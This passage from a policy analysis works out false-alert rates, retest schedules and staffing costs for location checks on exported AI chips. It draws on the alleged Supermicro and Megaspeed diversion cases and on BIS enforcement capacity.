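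There are about 5,000,000 lawful chips in the fleet on any day. About five of them fail both checks in a pair if r = 0, and about 505 do if r = 0.1. A correlation that most people would call weak increases the false alerts about a hundredfold, because a² is so small that even a small term added to it can be much larger than a² itself.

Dividing the formula by a gives the chance that a lawful chip that has just failed a check will fail the next one, a + r(1 − a). Because a is tiny, this chance is nearly equal to r. With a correlation of 0.1, about one false failure in ten repeats at the next check.

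The table shows the result for daily checks, when there are 41 newly diverted chips a day to set against the false alerts.

| Correlation r | False failures that repeat the next day | False alerts per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 5 | 89% |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 55 | 43% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 505 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2,500 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 5,000 | 0.8% |

For half the alerts to be true, r must be about 0.007 or less, so no more than about one false failure in 120 could repeat the next day. That looks hard to achieve if any of the fleet's register entries are outdated.

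However, the same value of r can mean very different amounts of work. If a tenth of the false failures came from uncorrected register errors and the rest from brief faults, r would be 0.1 and investigators would see the same 500 chips every day. They could correct those entries once, leaving about four false alerts a day. But r would also be 0.1 if there were no register errors and one network fault in ten lasted until the next day. About 450 new chips would then fail twice in a row each day, or roughly 165,000 a year, and there would be no entries to correct.

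The main studies of AI chip location checks don't give a value for r, but a verifier could easily estimate it from stored results. If 5,000 lawful chips failed on Monday and 505 of those failed again on Tuesday, r would be about 0.1. The verifier could then check whether the same chips were still failing on Friday to tell register errors from long network faults. Fleet Intelligence keeps its data for 365 days by default and lists resolved alerts separately from active ones, so a location check that stored its results the same way would have the necessary records.

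### What the rule costs

Retesting chips that fail a check gives diverted chips a second chance to pass. If misses are independent, a diverted chip has a 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, chance of failing both checks. A verifier who checked the fleet once at year's end and retested every failure once would find 12,150 of the 15,000 diverted chips, instead of the 13,500 found without retesting. False alerts would fall from about 5,000 to about five if r = 0, or about 500 if r = 0.1.

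With repeated checks the verifier finds nearly all the chips eventually, so the rule costs time instead. To work out how much, let N be the average number of checks it takes to see two failures in a row. The first check is a miss with probability 1 − s, and the count starts again. With probability s the chip fails and the verifier makes a second check, which may also be a miss and restart the count. So:

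N = 1 + (1 − s)N + s × (1 + (1 − s)N)

Solving this gives N = (1 + s) ÷ s², which is 2.35 checks at 90% sensitivity. The first check comes half an interval after the diversion on average, so the mean delay is (2.35 − 0.5) × T, or 1.85 intervals. With daily checks, the rule raises the mean delay from 0.6 days to 1.8, which hardly matters. The delay rises from 18 days to 55 with monthly checks, and from 223 days to 674 with yearly checks.

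Misses may also be correlated. Perhaps the check misses 10% of diverted chips because their new owners are good at faking a location, and it will keep missing them. The two-failures rule then doesn't reduce sensitivity, because the 90% that fail once will fail again. But 1,500 of the 15,000 diverted chips will never raise an alert, however often the verifier checks, so a year of daily checks would find 13,500 chips instead of the 15,000 given earlier. The formulas for mean delay apply only to chips that a check can catch. For professional smugglers, correlated misses seem more realistic than an independent 90% chance of detection each day, although nobody has measured this.

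Requiring three or more failed checks would remove most of the alerts from temporary faults that last through two checks, but not alerts from an outdated register entry, which would make every check fail.

### How long to wait before the second check

The second check has to come after the fault has had time to clear. The unsigned proposal has each landmark server send about 20 pings in sequence and use the fastest reply. This removes delays that come and go within seconds, but if the line is congested all afternoon, all 20 replies will be slow.

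Suppose every false failure comes from a network fault, and faults end at random and last six hours on average. The correlation between two checks t hours apart then falls roughly as e^(−t/6).

| Time between the two checks | Correlation r | False alerts per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.97 | 4,860 |
| 1 hour | 0.85 | 4,230 |
| 1 day | 0.02 | 97 |
| 2 days | 0.0003 | 7 |

A retest after ten minutes removes almost none of the false alerts, while a retest after a day removes 98% of them. These figures assume that faults typically last six hours. If they typically lasted a week, the verifier would need to wait several weeks to remove the same share.

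A verifier could check the whole fleet once a month and retest only the failed chips a day later. This avoids most of the 55-day delay that comes from waiting a month for the second result. The table compares this schedule with the other options, assuming that misses are independent and that register errors are left uncorrected.

| Schedule | False alerts in a year if r = 0 | False alerts in a year if r = 0.1 | Precision in the first year if r = 0.1 | Mean delay |
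|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily, alert on every failure | 1,825,000 | 1,825,000 | 0.8% | 0.6 days |
| Daily, alert on two failures in a row | 1,800 | 184,000 | 8% | 1.8 days |
| Monthly, alert on every failure | 60,000 | 60,000 | 20% | 18 days |
| Monthly, with failures retested a day later | 60 | 6,100 | 71% | 23 days |

Monthly checks with a next-day retest look like the best of these schedules unless the verifier has a good reason to find diverted chips within days. They take about five days longer than plain monthly checks to find the average diverted chip, and even with r = 0.1 they raise only a tenth as many false alerts. Daily checks with the two-failures rule are better if nearly all faults pass overnight, because they find diverted chips three weeks sooner and most of their alerts are still true. A verifier who doesn't know r could start with the monthly schedule and measure r from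 the retests.

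## Counting alerts by server, site and customer

One round of checks on the reference fleet produces 18,485 alerts, and 73% of them are true. The number of cases to investigate depends on how many alerts share a cause. Smugglers move chips in bulk and network faults hit whole buildings, so one cause can explain thousands of alerts. Suppose twelve smuggling schemes account for all the diverted chips. If each of the 4,985 false alerts has its own cause, there are 4,997 cases, and 0.2% of them involve smuggling. If one broken cable caused all the false alerts, there are 13 cases, and 92% involve smuggling.

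### Converting chips into servers and sites

At eight chips per server, the reference fleet has 625,000 servers. To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, we also assume they are split equally among 1,000 sites, each with 625 servers and 5,000 chips. Real sites vary a great deal in size.

The base rate can change depending on whether we count chips, servers or sites. The 15,000 diverted chips are 0.3% of all chips. If smugglers took complete servers, they took 1,875, also 0.3% of the total. If they took one chip from each of 15,000 servers, they tampered with 2.4% of servers. The share of sites affected could range from 0.3%, if smugglers emptied three sites, to 100%, if they took 15 chips from every site.

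Counting alerts by server also changes the false-alert rate. Suppose the verifier flags a server when any of its eight chips fails a check. If chips fail independently, this rule flags 0.8% of lawful servers, or about 4,970. It also catches nearly all of the 1,875 diverted servers, assuming smugglers took whole servers. Only 27% of the flagged servers are diverted, although 73% of the chip alerts from the same round are true. Flagging a server only when at least two of its chips fail would cut the false flags to about 17 and raise the diverted share of flagged servers to 99%.

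But chips in one server share a network connection, so they often fail together. If every fault hits all eight chips, about 620 lawful servers fail in each round and the two-chip rule removes none of them. Precision goes back to 73% if the check also catches or misses each diverted server as a whole.

Eight chips is also too few for some newer machines. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* describes Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 Blackwell Ultra chips. A fleet of 5,000,000 such chips would fill about 69,000 racks, and a bad connection at one rack could raise 72 alerts.

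### Two days with 5,000 false alerts

Suppose 5,000 lawful chips, scattered at random across the fleet, fail the location check on Monday. On Tuesday, an internet provider reroutes the line to one site, and all 5,000 chips there answer too slowly to pass.

| What the verifier counts | Monday: scattered errors | Tuesday: one network fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that raise an alert | 5,000 | 5,000 |
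| Servers with at least one alert | about 4,980 | 625 |
| Sites with at least one alert | about 993 | 1 |
| Cases | up to 5,000 | 1 |

Monday and Tuesday would look the same on a chart of daily chip alerts. One call to the site could explain all of Tuesday's alerts. Monday's may have thousands of separate explanations, though probably fewer than 5,000, since an owner who replaced 40 chips without updating the register would cause 40 alerts.

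Counting the sites with alerts works badly on Monday because nearly every site has one. The typical site has about five alerts among its 5,000 chips, as expected from the reference error rate. A site count is useful only if the verifier ignores sites with just a few alerts.

### How concentrated diversion is

Chip diversion appears to be concentrated in a few large cases. The allegations behind Epoch AI's smuggling estimate cover about 157,000 chips in twelve entries. Epoch AI attributes about 80,000 chips to the case involving the American server maker Supermicro and about 50,000 to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, which together make up about 83% of the total. The median entry is about 2,200 chips, and the smallest, involving a college student, is six.

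The true distribution may be less lopsided, because a billion-dollar scheme is more likely to attract prosecutors and reporters than a small broker is. Still, all small cases together would match these two only if the known ones were a tiny fraction of them, so the strength of the evidence for these two matters.

**Supermicro.** In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, its Taiwan manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, the indictment alleges that a company in south-east Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that servers it ordered were sent on to China in unmarked boxes. At least $510 million worth allegedly left between late April and mid-May 2025. At the average price implied by Epoch AI's figure of 80,000 chips,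 that would be about 16,000 chips. One buyer would therefore have diverted more chips in a few weeks than smugglers have taken from the entire reference fleet.

The 80,000 is an upper figure because it is based on the full $2.5 billion of hardware, and Epoch AI assumes in its model that between half and all of that hardware reached China.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that, according to the indictment, he helped stage dummy servers for an inspection in December 2025, after the real ones had gone to China. The charges against the others remain allegations. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending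 AI chips to China*. Liaw's trial has been moved from November to March 2027, according to Patel's (2026) *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*. Supermicro is not a defendant. After an independent review, it said in August that its current senior management had not known of the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

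**Megaspeed.** The main evidence is an inventory gap. Epoch AI quotes press reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at the sites. The difference is the 50,000 in Epoch AI's list.

"Missing" here means that Nvidia did not catalogue the chip, which could be in a warehouse. Some chips may have arrived too late to be catalogued. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, based on Malaysian trade records, that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025. If the 136,000 includes those chips and Nvidia had not yet catalogued them, about 32,000 missing chips remain unexplained.

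Late arrival can't explain most of the gap, though. A Bloomberg report reposted by Crypto News Navigator says that most of Megaspeed's Blackwell chips had arrived more than six months earlier, yet Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres. Nvidia said that it also inspected warehouses and that the hardware had not gone to China, but it declined to say whether the stored chips made up the difference. According to Stanciuc, Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

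Later searches have not settled the matter. The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026) cites an unnamed official who said police had found racks but no GPUs, and that investigators believed much of the hardware had gone to China. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that Megaspeed-related hardware had left his country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The Straits Times also reports that Bloomberg traced one GB300 rack to a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's former head, but could not establish how it got there. That rack accounts for at most 72 chips.

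The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice On Megaspeed* (2026) confirms that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation but announces no charges. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* reports that the United States blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November over possible diversion, and that internal company records seen by Reuters do not show hardware reaching China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to fully inventory its GPUs. Epoch AI allows that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips reached China, so a credible inventory could confirm or remove nearly a third of the chips on Epoch AI's list.

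### A base rate per customer

If a few buyers do most of the smuggling, it seems natural to measure the share of customers who divert chips. Suppose the reference fleet belongs to 500 customers and twelve of them are smuggling. The base rate per customer is then 2.4%, eight times the base rate per chip. If we count only customers who smuggle on the scale of the two largest cases, the rate is two in 500, or 0.4%.

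A count of two is a poor basis for a forecast. Even if both allegations are true and no large scheme has escaped notice, a count of two is consistent, by chance alone, with a long-run average anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2. This is the 95% interval for a Poisson count, which describes rare independent events. For 500 customers, that is a rate between 0.05% and 1.4%.

The base rate per chip depends on the same few customers. If diversion in the reference fleet were as concentrated as in Epoch AI's list, two customers would account for about 12,400 of the 15,000 diverted chips. If those two had never enrolled, the base rate would be 0.05% and precision would be 32% instead of 73%. A forecaster would therefore do better to calculate the alerts with and without one very large smuggler than to rely on the average.

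More cases would narrow the range, but there aren't many. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports a US total of 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration.

It is also hard to say what counts as one customer. Tom's Hardware reports that Singapore has charged a man whose two companies allegedly bought 917 servers with restricted Nvidia hardware from Aperia International in 41 transactions. At eight chips a server, that is about 7,300 chips. A verifier could count these purchases as 917 servers, 41 transactions, two customers or one case. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes another scheme, which American prosecutors call Operation Gatekeeper, in which smugglers allegedly used straw purchasers to hide where the chips were going. A verifier who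 counts registered company names would treat such buyers as unrelated, so it is better to group companies that share an owner, a director or a source of payment.

### A threshold for each site

A verifier can use concentration to find large diversions by waiting until a site has an unusual number of alerts. A lawful site of 5,000 chips with a 0.1% false-alert rate expects 5,000 × 0.001 = 5 false alerts per round. If errors are independent, the probability of exactly k false alerts is very close to the Poisson formula:

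**P(k) = e⁻⁵ × 5ᵏ ÷ k!**

Adding up the probabilities from the threshold upwards gives the chance that a lawful site reaches it.

| Alerts needed to flag a site | Chance per site and round | Lawful sites flagged per round, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2% | 32 |
| 15 | 0.02% | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0.00003% | 0.0003 |
| 25 | about 2 in 10 billion | 0.0000002 |

With a threshold of 25 alerts and daily checks of all 1,000 sites, the verifier would wrongly flag a site less than once in 10,000 years. A smuggler who emptied half a site would add about 2,250 alerts and be flagged at once. Small diversions, however, would stay below the threshold. The 50 shipments that C4ADS traced averaged about $268,000 in value. If a chip costs about $30,000, the average shipment held roughly nine, and losing that many would raise a site's expected alerts only from five to 13.

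The 10,000-year figure holds only if errors are independent. Suppose half of the false alerts come from network faults that make a whole site fail. If each site had a 0.05% chance of such a fault per round, the fleet would still average about 5,000 false alerts. That chance is more than two million times the one in the table. With daily checks, about 180 lawful sites a year would cross the threshold. Raising the threshold to 100 or even 1,000 wouldn't help, because each fault would produce 5,000 alerts.

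Smaller faults can also push a site past 25 alerts. If a site's 5,000 chips are in 72-chip racks and each rack has a 0.1% chance of failing as a unit, the site would still average five false alerts per round. But the alerts would come 72 at a time, so in any round about 67 of the 1,000 sites would have at least one failed rack and exceed 25 alerts.

Crossing the threshold therefore shows that many chips at a site have probably failed their location checks for a common reason, which may be a broken cable or smuggling. The pattern of failures can help distinguish the two. A broken cable should affect every customer who relies on it, whereas smuggling is more likely to affect chips that one customer bought together. The pattern is less useful at a site with only one customer, but the verifier could compare the failures with the network layout or ask the internet provider whether it had changed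 the route.

A verifier could set the threshold from each site's history instead of the Poisson formula. That would allow for a site whose connection often fails, but a smuggler could exploit it by making the connection look unreliable for a few months before removing the chips. A site with frequent outages should get a better connection or an inspection rather than a permanently higher threshold.

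### Choosing the unit

Sensitivity and the false-alert rate are best measured per chip, because the verifier tests chips. Investigations are best counted by the largest group of alerts that one cause could plausibly explain and one inquiry could settle. The group may include all the alerts from a server with a failed network card, a site with a rerouted line, or the chips that one owner bought through several companies, wherever those companies are registered.

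Grouping alerts can hide smuggling. If a smuggler removes three servers on the day of an outage, the alerts from their 24 chips will be among the site's 5,000. An investigator who closes the case as soon as the provider admits to the outage would miss the removed chips. The case should stay open until the site's chips pass a new check, and any that still fail should become a separate case.

Officials should publish chip counts and case counts side by side, with the size of the largest case. For the round with one broken cable, the report could look like this, assuming that the largest scheme has the same share of diverted chips as Supermicro has in Epoch AI's list:

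| Finding | Chips with alerts | Cases | Alerts in the largest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 13,500 | 12 | about 6,900 |
| No diversion | 4,985 | 1 | 4,985 |
| Total | 18,485 | 13 | about 6,900 |

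## Matching the number of alerts to the people who can examine them

Examining every alert from daily checks of the reference fleet would take about 511 full-time employees, more than the 299 positions in the whole BIS enforcement unit. The checks raise about 5,000 false alerts and 41 true ones a day. At 30 minutes each, these take about 2,520 hours a day, or 920,000 hours a year. The estimate assumes that a full-time employee works about 1,800 hours a year.

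The assumed half-hour per alert gives an analyst time to look up the owner, compare the alert with repair records and make a telephone call. If software did most of this and the analyst needed only five minutes, about 85 employees would be enough. Changing the schedule of checks can reduce staffing even more. The table still uses half an hour per alert. For the two schedules with a repeated check, it also assumes that one false failure in ten repeats the next day.

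| Schedule | Alerts in the first year | Hours | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily, alert on every failure | 1,840,000 | 920,000 | 511 |
| Weekly, alert on every failure | 275,000 | 137,500 | 76 |
| Daily, alert on two failures in a row | 199,000 | 99,500 | 55 |
| Monthly, alert on every failure | 74,900 | 37,450 | 21 |
| Monthly, with failures retested a day later | 20,800 | 10,400 | 6 |

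These staff would only sort the alerts. Somebody else would have to investigate the ones that look true.

### What BIS has

The latest staffing figures come from *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), the July testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee by the under secretary who runs BIS. The agency's total budget figures come from Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027 impacting export controls enforcement*.

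| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |
| Budget for all of BIS | $235 million | $450 million |

The 2027 column shows the administration's request, and Congress may grant less. Even the larger unit would need three-quarters of its positions to sort the alerts from daily checks, and BIS wants the new people for other work. The request includes 290 more agents and 57 positions to generate leads and prosecute cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. Kessler told the committee that his enforcement officials already had "more cases and leads than they can handle".

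Some of the 299 positions may be empty. In a July letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked how many employees had left BIS since January 2025. She cited a loss of about 20% across the Commerce Department, but that doesn't show how many left BIS. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last planned staffing for the whole bureau in 2016.

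The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finds out where exported goods are mainly through end-use checks, in which an American official visits the foreign buyer. Its *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 of these checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, or about seven per working day, for every kind of controlled export. Export control officers stationed abroad made about 88% of them. BIS had 11 such officers in 2022 and 2023. If 11 officers had made that 88% in 2025, each would have made about 147 checks, and if 25 had, each would have made about 65. Even 65 officers making 147 visits each would complete only about 9,600 a year, fewer than the false alerts from two days of daily location checks.

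The desk work falls behind too. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) looked at 642 checks that BIS had approved on goods shipped to China and Hong Kong over five years. It found that 99 were still open, and 23 of those had never taken place. Most of the other 76 had been carried out, but specialists hadn't rated them and sent them to a supervisor, and half of these had been open for more than a year. The case-management system can't send reminders about overdue checks, so supervisors have to look through the records one by one. BIS approved only 174 of these checks in 2024, the last year of the audit, and a system that falls behind at that volume would not cope with 5,000 alerts a day.

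Investigations take even longer. BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia and Belarus Export Controls* (2026). On that timescale, finding a chip after one day rather than three weeks makes little difference. BIS can act sooner by putting the buyer on an internal watch list, which brings closer scrutiny of later licence applications. But the audit found that BIS had promptly listed the buyer in only 26 of the 94 Russia-related checks that officers could not complete.

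### Who looks first

The exporter would probably examine the alerts before BIS did. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act required exporters to report any credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The final wording may differ, but a duty like this leaves the exporter to decide which alerts are credible. A single missing reply probably isn't credible evidence. CSIS points out that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, and that some data centres deliberately have no outside connection. A fast reply to a landmark server far from the registered site is much better evidence.

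The exporter can't simply ignore the rest of the alerts. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under existing BIS guidance, an exporter must inquire into "red flags" in a transaction and may not avoid information to stay ignorant. It is unclear whether BIS would treat a location check that fails months after the sale as a red flag, but a company that left thousands of these alerts unread would have trouble arguing that it had inquired.

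Companies are well placed to sort the alerts because they have sales and repair records and can telephone the customer. But they would be investigating the people who pay them, so they may excuse too much. A company afraid of penalties might instead forward every alert, which would leave BIS with the 5,000 a day. In the worst case, the company's own staff are involved, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case, where the co-founder has pleaded not guilty.

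BIS could guard against this by re-examining a random 1% of the alerts that companies close. With daily checks, that would be about 50 alerts a day, enough work for five full-time employees. Independent auditors could take on some of it, but Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS has no system for accrediting them.

### The false-alert rate that a programme can afford

A programme can start from the number of alerts its staff can examine and work backwards:

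**affordable false-alert rate = alerts examined per day ÷ chips checked per day**

Suppose the staff can examine 50 alerts a day. If the programme checks every chip in the reference fleet daily, the highest false-alert rate they can handle is 50 ÷ 5,000,000, or 0.001%, a hundredth of the 0.1% assumed for the fleet. Weekly checks cover about 714,000 chips a day, so the limit rises to 0.007%, and with monthly checks it is 0.03%. If the false-alert rate is 0.1%, the programme can check each chip at most once every 100 days.

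These rates are upper limits, because the formula doesn't account for the time spent examining true alerts. If smugglers divert 15,000 chips a year, 41 of the 50 daily examinations would be of diverted chips, leaving nine for false alerts. The highest false-alert rate the staff could handle with daily checks would then drop to about 0.0002%. With 1,500 diversions a year, it would be 0.0009%. The staff could handle somewhat higher rates if they examined related alerts together as one case.

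Nobody has shown that a location check can reach false-alert rates this low. Demonstrating a rate below 0.001% would take about 300,000 independent checks with no false alerts. The lowest rate in the published tests on ordinary computers was 2%, which is 2,000 times too high.

When staff are scarce, checking less often can find far more diverted chips. With daily checks, staff who can examine 50 alerts a day would get through about 1% of the 5,041 raised each day. If they picked those 50 at random, they would find about 150 of the 15,000 diverted chips in a year. With monthly checks and a next-day retest, the same staff would face about 57 alerts a day, could examine nearly nine in ten of them, and would find about 12,900 diverted chips.

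A programme could also rank the alerts instead of picking at random. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports that a working group on chip exports valued location checks mainly as a way to decide which chips deserve attention. Chips that stop responding or turn up in an unexpected country would come first. Ranking helps only if the top of the list contains a larger share of diverted chips than the rest. A smuggler who knows the ranking will try to make a diverted chip look like one in Johor with a congested network connection.

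### Adding a different test

Suppose every alert goes through another test, which clears 99% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the true ones. Each day, about 50 of the 5,000 false alerts and 37 of the 41 true ones would remain. Precision would rise from 0.8% to 43%, and sorting them would take about nine full-time employees instead of 511.

However, the added test wrongly clears about four diverted chips a day. With daily checks, most of these chips would fail again the next day and be examined again, unless their owners can fool the added test every time.

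The calculation assumes that the two tests err independently, meaning that a lawful chip that fails the location check is no more likely than other lawful chips to fail the second test. Another ping a few minutes later isn't independent, and paper records may not be either. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 false alerts come from outdated register entries, and the second test compares the chip with an inventory log copied from the same register. All 500 fail again, along with 1% of the other 4,500. That leaves 545 false alerts, and precision is only 6%.

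A good test relies on evidence that the network and the register can't affect. Avellar and Grunewald describe two suitable tests. In a video walkthrough, an auditor on a live video call asks the data centre's staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code, so that a recording won't work. In a return request, BIS names a chip by its serial number, and the owner has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy or trade office. It would be hard to bring a chip back from China in that time. They propose return requests for randomly chosen chips, but BIS could use them for chips that raise alerts.

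Neither test would work for 5,000 alerts a day. An embassy would need secure storage and people trained to recognise a swapped serial number, and an owner would not keep pulling chips out of working servers whenever a slow cable triggered an alert. An automated test should clear most of the alerts first.

Smugglers can also cause two tests to make the same error. A dummy server with copied stickers, like those in the Supermicro indictment, might fool a camera as easily as it would a visitor. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first and then having a powered-on chip prove its identity with its secret key, which a dummy couldn't do.

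### When a mostly false alert is worth examining

Low precision is acceptable if examining an alert is cheap enough. An alert is worth examining when:

**precision × value of finding a diverted chip > cost of the examination**

Dividing the cost of an examination by the value of a find gives the lowest precision at which the examination is worthwhile. Suppose a find is worth $30,000, about the price Chinese universities paid for one restricted chip. An automated re-check might cost $0.10 and a site visit abroad $10,000. A desk review by BIS would cost about $110 per half-hour, based on the enforcement budget divided across 299 positions at 1,800 hours each.

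| Examination | Assumed cost | Lowest precision that pays | Daily checks alone (0.8%) | After the added test (43%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated re-check | $0.10 | 0.0003% | Worth it | Worth it |
| Desk review | $110 | 0.4% | Worth it | Worth it |
| Site visit | $10,000 | 33% | Not worth it | Worth it |

An automated re-check is worth the cost even if only one alert in 300,000 is true, while a site visit is worth it only if at least one in three is. It therefore makes sense to accept very low precision from the first check and to spend more on an alert only after cheaper tests have failed to rule it out.

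The agency may be unable to pay for reviews that pass the cost test. Desk reviews of all 1,840,000 alerts a year would produce 15,000 finds, worth $450 million on these assumptions. The reviews would cost about $200 million, but the unit's whole budget is $122 million.

The $30,000 is the least reliable number here. A find is worth far more than one chip if it stops a front company's later shipments, but may be worth nothing if nobody follows it up. The cost per alert also varies. If one visit settles 100 alerts at the same site, each costs $100, and the visit breaks even at a precision of 0.33%.

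Agencies already send staff to check leads that mostly turn up no violation. In the Russia and Belarus audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General counted 676 end-use checks, of which 38 found signs of a violation and 94 could not be completed. BIS cited the combined share, almost 20%, as proof that the checks work. The 38 alone make up 5.6%. If each visit cost $10,000, each find would have to be worth nearly $180,000 on average to cover the cost of the visits, though visits may also deter violations by other buyers. The State Department runs similar checks on arms exports, and less than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find compliance improvements*.

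### Judging the programme over time

If the checks deter smugglers, precision will fall. Suppose the verifier uses monthly checks with a next-day retest and smugglers divert 15,000 chips in the first year. The checks find about 14,700 of them and raise 6,100 false alerts, so precision is 71%. A few years later, smugglers divert only 1,500 chips a year. The checks find 1,470, false alerts stay at 6,100, and precision is 19%. Staff spend 2.6 hours per diverted chip found, up from 0.7. A manager with a precision target would call this a failure, although smuggling from the fleet has fallen by 90%.

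The same figures could also result if the checks were failing because nine in ten smugglers had switched to untracked chips, or had learned to fake a location so well that no check catches them. In all three cases the agency would see 1,470 true alerts and 6,100 false ones.

Fines have the same weakness as a measure, because there would be nobody to fine if deterrence worked perfectly. Peters (2026), who heads export enforcement at BIS, told Congress that deterrence is the goal. He also said that his unit cost $87 million in fiscal year 2025 and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution.

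The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found in its May audit that BIS has "no real ability" to tell how much its existing end-use checks improve compliance. The auditors asked BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, arguing that a fixed number would push staff to rush their checks. The auditors replied that BIS already sets such targets in its annual plan. BIS has a point about incentives, and it also applies to precision, the share of alerts that are true. Staff can raise precision by ignoring every doubtful alert, which is a reason to publish other figures beside it.

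| Figure to report with precision | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Enrolled chips as a share of all exported chips | Shows how easily smugglers could switch to untracked chips |
| Inspections of randomly chosen chips that passed | Estimates how many diverted chips the checks miss |
| Number of diverted chips found, and the average delay | Shows what the checks achieve, whatever the number of false alerts |
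| Alerts confirmed, cleared and still unresolved | Keeps a backlog from disappearing out of the statistics |
| Staff hours per alert and per find | Shows whether the programme can afford its schedule |

An agency should report unresolved alerts separately because counting them as violations can greatly change the result. In the Russia and Belarus checks, counting the incomplete ones as violations raises the share from 5.6% to almost 20%. If an agency counted chips it never located as violations, it could report higher precision by investigating less.

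The mark-up on smuggled servers in China would provide some evidence from outside the programme. It should rise if the checks make smuggling harder, though it would also rise if Chinese companies wanted more chips.
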